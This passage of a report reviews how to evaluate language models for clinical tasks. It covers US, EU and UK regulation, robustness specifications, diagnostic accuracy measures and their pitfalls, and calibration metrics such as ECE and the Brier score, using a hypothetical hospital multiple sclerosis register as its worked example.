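The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring after. Innolitics argues that it should, because a study before launch tests only one fixed version, while monitoring can catch failures that no one predicted. This argument is reasonable for changes in patients or in a vendor's model, but much weaker for paraphrased prompts, since a developer can reword a prompt and rerun it on old notes before launch without exposing any patient to the result.

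Few if any products have been through such a review. MedTech Dive reported that no device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. Innolitics cites UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025, but describes it as a conversational layer around a fixed protocol. The two accounts may differ on whether that counts as a regulated use of generative AI.

### European and British law

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, which is binding, requires providers of "high-risk" systems to design them for an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, keep their performance consistent throughout their life, and state the accuracy figures in the instructions for use. The systems must also be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies, including those that arise when people interact with them. This could cover reworded prompts, but Article 15 does not mention prompts, calibration or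 abstention.

A tool that suggests diagnoses will usually be high-risk under the EU AI Act, because EU device law requires an outside body to assess most such software. The research register would normally be neither a medical device nor high-risk. The Act also exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research.

As adopted in 2024, the Act applies these duties to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this to 2 August 2028 at the latest. Under either timetable, Article 15 does not yet bind developers of diagnostic tools in late 2026, although the EU's existing device law does.

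In Great Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) enforces the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which are also binding and also apply according to intended purpose. The MHRA considers a general-purpose language model unlikely to be a device if its developer makes no medical claims for it, but a model that someone adapts for a medical purpose probably is one. The diagnostic tool would therefore need to comply, and the research register probably would not. The regulations long predate these models and have no provisions on rewording prompts or declining to answer. Their provisions on calibration concern keeping equipment accurate.

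### Guidance for health systems

Two other documents are voluntary but depend less on how a device is defined. In January 2024 the World Health Organization (WHO) published guidance on large multimodal models, its term for generative models that can accept several kinds of data. The guidance has more than 40 recommendations for governments, developers and health services. One is that developers should design models to perform well-defined tasks with the necessary accuracy and reliability. This recommendation applies to both of the hospital's possible tools, but it does not specify how to measure reliability.

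In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry and academic group, issued guidance on using AI responsibly. Its seven headings are governance, privacy and transparency, data security, quality monitoring, safety event reporting, risk and bias assessment, and training. The guidance covers clinical, administrative and operational tools, including the diagnostic tool and most chart abstraction, though a register used only for research is a borderline case. Calibration, abstention and prompts do not appear in the headings, and a hospital could choose whether to include them in its quality monitoring.

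| Text | Binding? | What escapes it | Calibration, abstention or rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| US device law, as the FDA interprets it | The law is; the guidance is not | Research registers and many tools for clinicians | Not in the four criteria |
| FDA draft on AI-enabled devices | No | Anything that is not a device | Calibration for some outputs; a check on discarded cases; no mention of prompts in the validation sections |
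| FDA discussion paper | No | Anything that is not a device | All three, according to Innolitics |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Yes, but not yet for medical devices | Systems that are not high-risk | None by name |
| UK Medical Devices Regulations | Yes | General-purpose models without medical claims | No provision on abstention or rewording |
| WHO guidance | No | AI that is not generative | Reliability in general terms |
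| Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI | No | Possibly tools used only for research | Not in the seven headings |

As of late 2026, none of the binding texts reviewed here explicitly requires testing whether a language model's answers remain stable when the prompt is reworded. The research register falls outside nearly all of these requirements, so the hospital has to set its own standard.

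### Turning robustness into named tests

A general duty of robustness is hard to check because almost any test could satisfy it. *Robustness tests for biomedical foundation models should tailor to specifications* (Xian, Baker and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 50 biomedical models and found that 31.4% came with no robustness test. The most common evidence, given for a third of the models, was similar performance on several datasets, which is weak evidence because the differences between the datasets are generally unknown. Only 9.8% of the models were tested on data from an outside site.

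Xian and colleagues propose writing a robustness specification for each task, which lists the changes most likely to cause trouble in use. For each entry, developers identify what changes and which aspect of performance must hold up, then build a few tests. The changes should be realistic. A common method in machine learning alters a text by up to a set number of characters to find a version that makes the model fail, but many of those versions are strings that no clinician would type. Xian and colleagues would give priority to misspellings and swapped medical terms.

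One of their two worked examples is a chatbot for over-the-counter medicines. Its nine scenarios include conversations of up to 12 turns, missing patient information, harmful drug interactions, and paraphrases and typos in the prompt. The chatbot may refuse to continue if a patient won't provide enough information, and it should refuse requests for prescription drugs. The specification therefore covers rewording and some forms of abstention, but it has no entry for calibration.

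For the hospital's register, a specification might look like the next table. The pass marks are invented.

| Expected change | What should happen | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| A colleague rewords the question | The answer stays the same | At most 4 of 200 answers change |
| A note uses "RRMS" for the full name of the subtype | The answer stays the same | At most 2 of 200 answers change |
| A note mentions multiple sclerosis but no subtype | The model answers "no" | At most 1 false "yes" in 50 such notes |
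| Notes come from another clinic's template | Accuracy holds up | A fall of no more than 3 percentage points |

This report adds the pass marks. Xian and colleagues describe their example systems as "extensively tested" under each scenario but don't say how many tests that takes or how many failures are acceptable. Without those numbers, a developer could try two paraphrases, see some answers change, and still mark the item as met.

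The choice of scenarios matters just as much. Xian and colleagues consider it sufficient to test the changes people commonly anticipate in use, which keeps the work manageable. But a developer who writes the list can leave out a known weakness, and even an honest developer will miss some problems. Under the FDA's draft, developers would submit their study plans and explain any departures from them, which partly addresses deliberate omissions. Similarly, the hospital could have the neurologists and the staff who will edit the prompt agree on the list before anyone sees the model's answers.

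## Accuracy: what a score shows and what it leaves out

A pass mark such as "accuracy may fall by no more than 3 percentage points at another clinic" is useful only if the hospital knows its model's original accuracy. Accuracy is the share of answers that match the reference standard. Almost every study reports it, and few report much else. If the hospital runs its prompt once on each of the 200 notes and the model gets 152 right, the model's accuracy is 76%.

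Of the 48 errors, 30 are false "no" answers and 18 are false "yes" answers. Accuracy would still be 76% if those numbers were reversed.

### Errors in each direction

Four other measures keep the two kinds of error apart:

- Sensitivity: of the 120 notes that record relapsing-remitting multiple sclerosis, the model answers "yes" to 90, or 75%.
- Specificity: of the 80 notes that don't, it answers "no" to 62, or 77.5%.
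- Positive predictive value: of its 108 "yes" answers, 90 are right, or 83%.
- Negative predictive value: of its 92 "no" answers, 62 are right, or 67%.

Which of these measures matters most depends on how people use the model's answers. If a nurse checks every "yes" before the patient joins the register, a false "yes" takes a few minutes to correct, but nobody will look at the false "no" answers, so sensitivity matters most. If researchers take patients straight from the register for a drug study, positive predictive value matters more, because one in six of the patients they pick won't have the subtype on record.

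Predictive values also depend on how common the condition is. Suppose the hospital now runs the same model, with the same sensitivity and specificity, on 1,000 notes from its general neurology clinic, only 40 of which record the subtype.

| | The 200 notes | 1,000 general clinic notes |
|---|---|---|
| Notes that record the subtype | 120 (60%) | 40 (4%) |
| Correct "yes" / false "no" | 90 / 30 | 30 / 10 |
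| Correct "no" / false "yes" | 62 / 18 | 744 / 216 |
| Sensitivity | 75% | 75% |
| Specificity | 77.5% | 77.5% |
| Accuracy | 76% | 77.4% |
| Positive predictive value | 83% | 12% |
| Negative predictive value | 67% | 99% |

In the general clinic, about seven of every eight patients on the register would be listed by mistake, even though accuracy has gone up slightly. A program that answered "no" to every note would be 96% accurate in that clinic but would find none of the patients who belong on the register.

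The general formula, with *p* for the share of notes that record the subtype, is:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × *p*) / (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*))

When *p* is small, the false "yes" answers in the second half of the denominator swamp the correct ones, unless specificity is very high.

The 12% is probably too pessimistic. Specificity would likely be higher in the general clinic, because a note about migraine is easier to reject than a note that records a different subtype of multiple sclerosis, but the hospital would have to test the model there to find out. A reader can't make even this rough estimate from an accuracy figure alone.

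### Who decides what is correct

All of these measures assume that the reference standard is correct. The hospital relies on its three neurologists, while other studies use a published final diagnosis or the answer key of a teaching case. When a question has no single answer, a panel can grade the responses instead. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with Kenyan clinicians on 507 local cases. Without knowing who had written each response, physicians rated it from 1 to 5 in 11 areas, including safety and whether it suited the setting.

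Disagreement among clinicians limits what an accuracy score can show. Suppose the hospital's two neurologists disagreed on 30 of the 200 notes. The model might match 136 of the 170 labels they agreed on (80%), but only 16 of the 30 that the third neurologist settled (53%), which is little better than chance. Some of the 48 answers counted as errors would then match the label one of the neurologists had given. Reporting the two groups of notes separately takes one extra line in a paper and shows readers how much the model's accuracy differs between them.

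The final labels can be wrong too. Correcting a label on a yes-or-no question turns a right answer into a wrong one or the reverse, so if 10 labels are wrong, the model's true score could be anywhere from 142 to 162 out of 200 (71% to 81%). Labelling more notes won't narrow that percentage range if the neurologists keep making mistakes at the same rate.

When the output is a diagnosis, researchers must also decide how closely it has to match the reference to count as correct. Satalkin (2026), in *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models*, compared a system called Doctorina with eight physicians on 150 synthetic consultations in Polish. Doctorina's main diagnosis matched the reference in 82.0% of cases, against 57.0% for the physicians. Under a looser rule that also accepted the alternatives on the reference list, the scores were 97.3% and 85.0%. The change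 of rule alone reduced the gap from 25 percentage points to about 12.

### How far chance can move a score

Another 200 notes from the same clinic would give a somewhat different score. The usual approximation for a 95% confidence interval is

accuracy ± 1.96 × √(accuracy × (1 − accuracy) / number of cases)

which gives 76% ± 6 points for the hospital, or about 70% to 82%. Sensitivity rests on only 120 notes, so its interval is wider, at about 67% to 83%. Halving the width of an interval takes four times as many cases.

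This makes the hospital's 3-point pass mark hard to check. If the hospital compared 200 notes from its own clinic with 200 from another, the uncertainty in the difference would be more than 8 points either way. Measuring the difference to within 3 points would take about 1,560 notes from each clinic.

Running the same cases again measures a model's accuracy on those cases more precisely but reveals almost nothing about its accuracy on new ones. Litwin and Parente (2026), in *Performance of Claude 3.5 Sonnet Compared to Human Readers*, gave an older model 20 diagnostic puzzles from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) many times over. It was right about half the time overall, but it always got nine cases right, always got ten wrong and got the remaining one right in 90% of attempts.

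### MAI-DxO and simulated patients

In October 2026, Microsoft published a striking accuracy result for its system MAI-DxO in *Science*. The system directs a language model to play a panel of clinical experts working on a case together. It chooses what to ask about the patient's history, orders tests, and revises its hypotheses as the results come in, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026). Most medical AI models instead receive all the facts at once.

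In *SDBench*, by Nori, Daswani and colleagues, the system being tested starts with a short case summary that doesn't reveal the diagnosis. A "gatekeeper" program holds the full case and answers the system's questions from it. If the system orders a test that the case doesn't mention, the gatekeeper makes up a realistic result. Once the system commits to a diagnosis, a judge program scores it against the true one from 1 to 5, and a 4 or 5 counts as correct.

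On 304 complex NEJM cases, MAI-DxO reached the expected diagnosis 83% of the time, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references, and 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians scored 47%.

Chance can't explain gaps of that size, since the confidence interval around 83% of 304 cases is about 4 points either way. The study is good evidence that the system can choose its own questions and tests well enough to reach the recorded diagnosis, which is harder than answering a multiple-choice exam.

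It is less clear how much the score shows about real patients. The journal chooses its cases because they are difficult, and each has an answer, so they can't show how often the system would suggest a rare disease when the patient has a common one. The emergency cases help fill that gap. But the benchmark's hospital cases resemble discharge summaries, which doctors write after reaching a diagnosis, so they may already emphasise the facts that support it. The physicians also worked alone, whereas a doctor with a baffling patient would normally call a specialist. EconoTimes notes that the study included no specialist teams and did not measure patient outcomes.

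An earlier study in *Science*, from April 2026, came closer to ordinary care. Researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center gave an OpenAI model real cases from Beth Israel Deaconess's emergency department. They graded its diagnoses at three points between triage and admission, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026). Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports that the model was correct or nearly correct 67% of the time, compared with 55% for physicians. That lead is much smaller than MAI-DxO's. With only 76 cases, the confidence interval around 67% runs from about 56% to 78%. The hospital had already treated these patients, so the model did not affect their care.

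Microsoft plans a study at the same hospital in which patients will talk to MAI-DxO while physicians assess them independently. This would test the system's accuracy on patients who have not yet been diagnosed. A separate study would be needed to find out whether patients do better when their doctors use the system.

### Twenty-one models and 29 cases

*Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, *JAMA Network Open*, April 2026) reached a much gloomier conclusion about language models from scores that look just as good. The study tested 21 models on 29 teaching cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. Each case goes from a differential diagnosis (the list of conditions that could explain the findings) through tests and a final diagnosis to treatment. At each step the model had to select every correct option. Medical students marked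 the answers against the manual's key, one student per answer.

The models' overall accuracy ranged from 0.81 to 0.90. Yet on questions about the differential diagnosis, failure rates often exceeded 80%, counting any answer that wasn't fully correct as a failure. Both figures can be true if accuracy includes partial credit. For example, a model that judges each of ten options correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others, will get all ten right in only 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, of its attempts, and so will fail 89% of the time.

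Which figure is fairer depends on how the model is used. A doctor who wants a reminder of possible diagnoses may accept a list with one item too many, but not one that omits a heart attack. Neither figure distinguishes between those two mistakes. The study was not designed to compare models with clinicians, so there is no human score to set beside the 80%. Rao and colleagues conclude that current models lack the reasoning needed for safe clinical use. That goes further than their data support, particularly because they switched off the optional reasoning setting in models that had one, and the newest models they tested, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, date from 2025.

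They also argue that overall accuracy hides weak spots, and propose a replacement called PrIME-LLM. It plots a model's accuracy in five domains on five spokes, joins the points, and divides the enclosed area by the area for a perfect model. A model with the same accuracy *a* in every domain therefore scores *a*², so 0.81 becomes 0.66 and 0.90 becomes 0.81. This squaring accounts for much of the new score's wider spread, and the two measures rank the models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.98. The area also depends on the order of the spokes, which has no clinical meaning. The five separate accuracies are more useful than either summary.

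The study's 16,254 responses provide less evidence than the same number of independent responses would, because each model answered the same 258 questions three times, and those questions all concern the same 29 patients. Rao and colleagues report standard errors of at most 0.02 and take them as a sign that results were consistent between runs. Those errors don't show how much the scores would change with 29 different patients.

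### What an average hides

A mean score gives trivial and dangerous errors the same weight unless the scoring separates them. *A Multi-Domain Red Teaming Framework for Safety, Robustness, and Fairness Evaluation* (Feier, Kocaman and colleagues, 2026) looked for dangerous errors by red teaming, which means testing a system with inputs meant to make it fail. The researchers gave 690 invented scenarios to 11 models, altering some by changing the wording or the patient's demographics, removing context, or adding conflicting details. They scored each response from 0 to 1.

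| Model | Mean score | Worst score |
|---|---|---|
| X-BAI | 0.984 | 0.63 |
| GPT-5 | 0.979 | 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.973 | 0.00 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.887 | 0.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.791 | 0.00 |

Claude Opus 4.1 had the third-highest mean of the 11 models but failed at least one scenario completely. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older model, had a far lower mean, but its lowest score was 0.53, the same as GPT-5's. Feier and colleagues conclude that worst cases and variance are better guides to clinical reliability than the mean.

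They are right that the mean is not enough, but a minimum is an unreliable replacement because it can depend on a single response. Defining a serious failure in advance and counting how many occur would be more reliable. Even if a model has no serious failures in *n* independent scenarios, its true rate of serious failure could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. That upper limit is about one in 230 for 690 scenarios and one in 67 for the hospital's 200 notes.

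This study's results also call for some caution. GPT-5 scored the responses first, including its own, and people checked about 10% of the scores, including those for all the high-risk scenarios. They found that GPT-5 tended to be too generous when a response sounded kind but left out a necessary safety step, for instance with chest pain or suicidal thoughts. All nine authors work at one company, John Snow Labs. Because they wrote the scenarios to provoke failures, the failure rates don't apply to ordinary patients.

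Averages can also hide poor results for particular groups. Suppose 20 of the hospital's 200 patients are over 65, and the model is right on 10 of their notes and on 142 of the other 180. Accuracy is 50% for the older patients and 79% for the rest, but 76% overall. With only 20 notes, the interval for the older group runs from about 28% to 72%, so the hospital would need more of their notes before drawing a conclusion. In the red-teaming study, errors on questions of fairness rose by 10–20% when the testers changed the patient's demographics. Ferreira and Rosa (2026), in *Large language models in healthcare*, found an analysis of bias in only 18 of 78 studies.

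A score also depends on the mix of questions. *Discrepancy between medical knowledge and clinical reasoning* reports that models came close to experts overall on an exam in prenatal diagnosis and did very well on factual recall. But on questions built around a patient's case, even the best model scored as much as 25 points below the chief physician. An exam with more recall questions would have made the models look better.

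A high score may also reflect memory. Developers train language models on public text, and if that text includes a test question and its answer, the model may reproduce the answer without working it out. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't exclude this, because the MSD cases are public. *Assessing the Utility of ChatGPT Throughout the Entire Clinical Workflow*, a 2023 study by some of the same researchers, reported that ChatGPT scored 71.7% on all 36 of the manual's cases then available. Newer models do better, but these scores don't show how much of the improvement comes from skill and how much from exposure to the cases. The hospital has an advantage here because its notes have never been on the internet.

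Finally, an accuracy score is specific to the prompt used. Rao and colleagues asked each question exactly as the manual words it, so their three runs show variation between attempts but not between wordings. The hospital's 76% also comes from a single prompt, and a reworded one could get the same score but different notes wrong.

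## Calibration: whether confidence matches correctness

The hospital's model got 48 of the 200 notes wrong, an accuracy of 76%. It will make similar mistakes on the thousands of notes that no neurologist has labelled, and the overall accuracy doesn't show which notes those will be. A confidence score might, provided that it matches how often the model is right.

A model is calibrated if each confidence score it gives matches how often answers with that score are right. It is overconfident if fewer answers are right than its scores imply, and underconfident if more are.

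Discrimination is separate from calibration and means that right answers tend to get higher confidence scores than wrong ones. A system that gave every answer a confidence of 0.76 would be perfectly calibrated on the 200 notes, because 76% of its answers are right. But it would have no discrimination, so its scores wouldn't help a neurologist choose which notes to check.

The hospital's system has some of both properties, as the table shows.

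| Confidence band | Notes | Right answers | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 100 | 90 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Middle | 60 | 42 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Low | 40 | 20 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

The model is overconfident in every band. Its accuracy does fall as its confidence falls, though, so the scores carry some information.

The usual measure of discrimination is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 means ranking no better than chance. The hospital's 152 right and 48 wrong answers make 7,296 pairs. If every note has the mean confidence of its band, the right answer scores higher in 4,260 pairs and ties in 2,056, so the AUROC is (4,260 + 2,056/2)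 / 7,296, or about 0.72.

Halving every confidence score would leave the AUROC at 0.72, because the order of the answers would stay the same. But calibration would be very poor, because answers in the top band would have a confidence score of 47.5% but be right 90% of the time.

### Measuring calibration

A reliability diagram shows calibration by plotting each band's mean confidence on the horizontal axis and its accuracy on the vertical axis. A perfectly calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. All three of the hospital's points lie below it, which indicates overconfidence.

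Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. It is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of cases in each band:

ECE = Σ (cases in band / all cases) × |accuracy in band − mean confidence in band|

For the hospital, the ECE is 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.075. Because the formula uses absolute differences, an underconfident model could also have an ECE of 0.075. To tell whether a model is overconfident or underconfident, a reader needs the diagram or the mean confidence, which here is 0.835 against an accuracy of 0.76.

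The Brier score needs no bands. It is the average squared difference between each answer's confidence and its outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ (confidence − outcome)²

A lower Brier score is better. A right answer at 0.95 confidence adds 0.0025 to the sum, while a wrong answer at the same confidence adds about 0.90. The hospital's score is about 0.164. The system that always assigns 0.76 confidence would score 0.182, which is worse, even though its ECE is 0.

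The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a model gets the best expected score by reporting the probability it assigns to being right. Partly for this reason, *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses it as the main measure in a test of 15 models. The paper describes lower values as better calibration, but the score also depends on accuracy and discrimination. If the hospital removed all of its model's miscalibration by changing the three confidence scores to 0.90, 0.70 and 0.50, the Brier score would fall only from 0.164 to 0.158. Most of the remaining 0.158 comes from right and wrong answers sharing the same confidence scores.

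### How bands and small samples distort ECE

ECE depends on where the evaluator draws the bands, even when the model's answers and confidence scores stay the same. Suppose the hospital's top band consists of 50 notes at 0.99, of which 42 are right, and 50 notes at 0.91, of which 48 are right. The model is overconfident by 0.15 on the first 50 notes and underconfident by 0.05 on the others. In a single band these errors partly cancel out, leaving the gap of 0.05 in the table. If the evaluator splits the band, the average gap within it becomes 0.10 and the overall ECE rises from 0.075 to 0.10.

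Narrow bands cause a different problem when there are few cases. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives 200 answers, all with confidence close to 0.8, and an evaluator sorts them into ten bands of 20. Each band should contain 16 right answers, but by chance some will contain 14 and others 18. ECE counts deviations in both directions as error, so they don't cancel out. The model's ECE would be about 0.07 on average, almost as high as the hospital's.

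With the three wider bands in the table, chance alone would produce an ECE of about 0.03, so the overconfidence seen at the hospital is probably real. A calibrated model with the same confidence scores would be expected to get about 167 notes right, give or take 5, but this one got 152.

Two ECE figures are comparable only if the evaluators used similar bands and similar numbers of cases. Many studies use ten bands of equal width, which puts nearly all of a model's answers in one band if it almost always reports a confidence between 0.9 and 1. Some researchers instead choose the boundaries so that each band holds about the same number of cases.

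### Three ways to get a confidence score

When a language model answers "yes", a hospital needs a separate step to estimate how likely the answer is to be right. It can read the probability of the answer token, ask the model to state a percentage, or run the prompt repeatedly and measure how often the answers agree.

To use token probabilities, the hospital needs the numbers that the model computes just before it writes its answer. Suppose it gives "yes" a probability of 0.72 and "no" 0.18, with the remaining 0.10 spread over tokens that don't answer the question. The hospital discards those tokens and rescales, so its confidence in "yes" is 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.18) = 0.80. Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Fails*, did the equivalent for multiple-choice questions with the formula

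confidence in option *k* = exp(*s*ₖ) / Σ exp(*s*ⱼ)

where *s* is the raw score the model gives each option's letter and the sum runs over all the options.

This method needs only one run per note, but commercial interfaces may not return the probabilities. Tahermazandarani and colleagues could not get them for GPT-5. In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer reports that the interface returned none when the request enforced a fixed output format, as a hospital might do to guarantee a "yes" or "no" answer. A developer in another thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, got the probabilities from GPT-5.4 with its reasoning switched off, but not from the smaller GPT-5.4-mini.

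Even where token probabilities are available, they are harder to use as a measure of confidence when the model reasons before answering. If a model has just written three paragraphs concluding that the note records relapsing-remitting multiple sclerosis, "yes" will have a probability close to 1. Another run might have reasoned its way to "no" and given it an equally high probability. The probability of the final token depends on the reasoning already written, so it doesn't account for the chance that the model would have reasoned differently.

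The hospital can ask the model for a confidence percentage through any interface, including a chat window. It can add "give your confidence from 0 to 100" to its prompt, or show the model its own answer in a second prompt and ask how certain it is. But the model produces the percentage the same way it produces any other text, so "90" is not guaranteed to mean a 90% chance of being right.

To measure agreement, the hospital runs the same prompt several times with random sampling and counts the answers. If 16 of 20 runs say "yes", the confidence in "yes" is 0.80. This needs no special access, but 20 runs cost 20 times as much as one, and the method fails when a model makes the same mistake every time. In the study by Litwin and Parente, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 10 of 20 diagnostic puzzles wrong on every attempt. On any puzzle where it gave the same wrong diagnosis every time, its agreement score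 would have been 1.

Some researchers summarise agreement with Shannon entropy, which measures how widely answers are spread. Han, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases*, used the score 1 − *H* / log₂ *k*, where *k* is the number of possible answers, *p* is the share of runs that gave each answer, and *H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p* is the entropy. The score is 1 if all runs agree and 0 if they are spread evenly. It can rank answers well, but it isn't a probability. With 16 "yes" and 4 "no" answers to the hospital's question, it would be only 0.28, although 80% of the answers are "yes".

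### Why free text is harder

All three methods are simplest when the answer is a fixed label. In free text, a model can express the same finding as "relapsing-remitting MS", "RRMS" or "MS with relapses and remissions". The probability of the finding is divided among these and other wordings, and a long sentence has a tiny probability even if every fact in it is right. Agreement is also harder to count, because a person or program has to decide which answers mean the same thing.

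A single confidence score for a whole answer can also be inadequate. If a summary contains 20 independent facts, each with a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all 20 are right is only 36%. A doctor couldn't tell from that score which facts are doubtful.

Wording alone can also convey certainty. Maida, Facciorusso and colleagues (2026) used "calibration" in this different sense in *Risk of Guideline Overselling and Certainty Inflation in GPT-5 Responses*. They gave GPT-5.2 cases based on 59 statements from bowel guidelines, and three experts judged whether the tone of each reply fitted the strength of the recommendation and its supporting evidence. The tone fitted in 44 replies (74.6%), but in only 5 of the 15 about weak recommendations. In the rest, the model tended to turn cautious suggestions into firm instructions.

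When Maida and colleagues added one sentence instructing the model to match its wording to the evidence, the tone fitted in 56 replies (94.9%), a large improvement. However, the experts knew how strong each recommendation was, and the new instruction described almost exactly what they were scoring. The study did not measure numerical confidence or the chance that a reply was wrong, so the 94.9% can't be compared with an ECE.

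### What older models showed

Most of the medical evidence comes from models that newer ones have surpassed. The numbers are out of date, but they still show how each way of measuring confidence can fail.

Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions*, asked 12 models to state a percentage for each option in 1,965 exam questions. They report that average confidence differed by only 0.6 to 5.4 percentage points between right and wrong answers. But their table shows a gap of 5.9 points for Llama-3-70B, and four models that were more confident when wrong, including Qwen2-7B, which averaged 76.4% for wrong answers and 74.5% for right ones.

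GPT-4o's average confidence was 64.4% when it was right and 59.0% when it was wrong. This gap is small compared with the spread of the scores, which had a standard deviation of about 15 points in both groups. If the scores followed a roughly bell-shaped distribution, the gap corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.60. GPT-4o was also underconfident on average, with an accuracy of 74% and a mean confidence of 63%, so not every model in the study was overconfident.

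Other models barely varied their stated confidence. *Zero-shot multimodal large language models underperform a domain-trained CNN baseline* tested models on X-rays of children's wrists and found that Gemini 1.5 Pro gave a confidence of 90 for 99.4% of the images.

Token probabilities did much better than stated confidence in a direct comparison. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) tested both scores in nine models on 2,522 questions from the US medical licensing exam. The AUROC for token probabilities ranged from 0.71 for Phi-3-Mini to 0.87 for GPT-4o, although the paper's main table lists 0.70 for GPT-3.5. In the same table, the AUROC for stated confidence ranges from 0.51 to 0.70. The study left out Claude and Gemini because their interfaces did not provide token probabilities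 at the time.

Calibration improved less than discrimination. GPT-4o's Brier score was 0.10 with stated confidence and 0.09 with token probabilities, and all nine models still tended to be overconfident. A hospital could have used the token probabilities to decide which answers to check first, but it could not have assumed that an answer with a score of 0.95 had a 95% chance of being correct.

The questions also had a single correct letter, so the whole answer was one token. In *Mind the Gap*, Testoni and Calixto (2026) let models write longer answers to 1,810 multiple-choice questions and averaged the probabilities of all the tokens. This worked poorly. For the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-70B, the AUROC was 0.66 and the ECE 0.168, compared with 0.84 and 0.051 for the spread of ten sampled answers. The two studies don't really conflict, because most of the tokens in a long answer have little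 to do with which option the model chose.

Testoni and Calixto built on an earlier comparison of the three methods, which used open-ended questions and models from the GPT-4 generation. Agreement among samples generally gave the best discrimination in that study too. Its researchers generated 15 answers to each question and measured agreement in two ways. When a program compared the answers' meanings numerically, the AUROC was 0.68 to 0.79, but calibration was poor because nearly all the agreement scores fell between 0.8 and 1.0. When GPT-4 counted how many answers matched the most common one, the AUROC was slightly lower, at 0.66 to 0.74, but calibration was better.

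*Mind the Gap* contains an even clearer case of the two properties coming apart. In a run at temperature 1, the small Llama-3.2-3B had an AUROC of 0.87 and an ECE of 0.101, while Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B had a lower AUROC of 0.78 but a much better ECE of 0.030. A hospital that wanted to rank notes for checking would prefer the first model's scores, and one that wanted to quote a probability would prefer the second's. (The first model was right on only 42% of the questions, which would probably rule it out anyway.)

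The paper's calibration figures for GPT-4.1 are harder to accept. On questions about speech and language pathology, the model was right 31% of the time and its AUROC was 0.50, meaning its confidence scores didn't separate right answers from wrong ones. At that accuracy, such scores can't produce a Brier score below about 0.21, yet the paper reports 0.016 as the average of the Brier score and ECE.

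Exam questions may also overstate how well models would do on patients. Gao, Myers and colleagues (2024), in *Position Paper On Diagnostic Uncertainty Estimation from Large Language Models*, used the records of 660 hospital patients and asked two open models whether each patient had sepsis, an irregular heartbeat or heart failure. The average AUROC was about 0.50 for both token probabilities and stated percentages. The token probabilities stayed between 0.323 and 0.337 whatever the patient's condition. A conventional classifier trained on the same kind of records did better.

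That task is harder than the hospital's because the models had to estimate disease risk from vital signs and laboratory results rather than find a written diagnosis. Still, the result shows that a number that looks like a probability can contain almost no information about the patient.

### GPT-5 and its contemporaries

Tests of newer models show better calibration, at least on exam questions. In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) tested six models on MedMCQA, a collection of questions from Indian medical entrance exams. They drew 100 questions from each of 20 specialties and used a second prompt to ask each model to rate its confidence in its answer from 0 to 100.

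| Model | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 0.091 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 0.092 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 |

Gemini 2.5 was nearly as accurate as GPT-5 but clearly less well calibrated. Across specialties, the average ECE ranged from 0.041 for skin diseases to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were consistently overconfident.

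These figures probably exaggerate the miscalibration of the best models, because Boie and colleagues calculated ECE separately for each specialty and then averaged the results. On 100 questions, a perfectly calibrated model with 90% accuracy would have an ECE of about 0.02 if all its scores fell in one band, and about 0.05 if they were spread evenly over four. The skin disease result could therefore be mostly noise. The preventive medicine result is too large for that, although its questions may have been harder or more ambiguous.

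Boie and colleagues also write that an ECE of 0.10 translates into confidently wrong recommendations in at least one in ten decisions, but this doesn't follow. A model whose confidence is always 0.90 has an ECE of 0.10 if all its answers are correct. The hospital's model has an ECE of 0.075, but it gave wrong answers in the top band for 10 of the 200 notes, or 5%.

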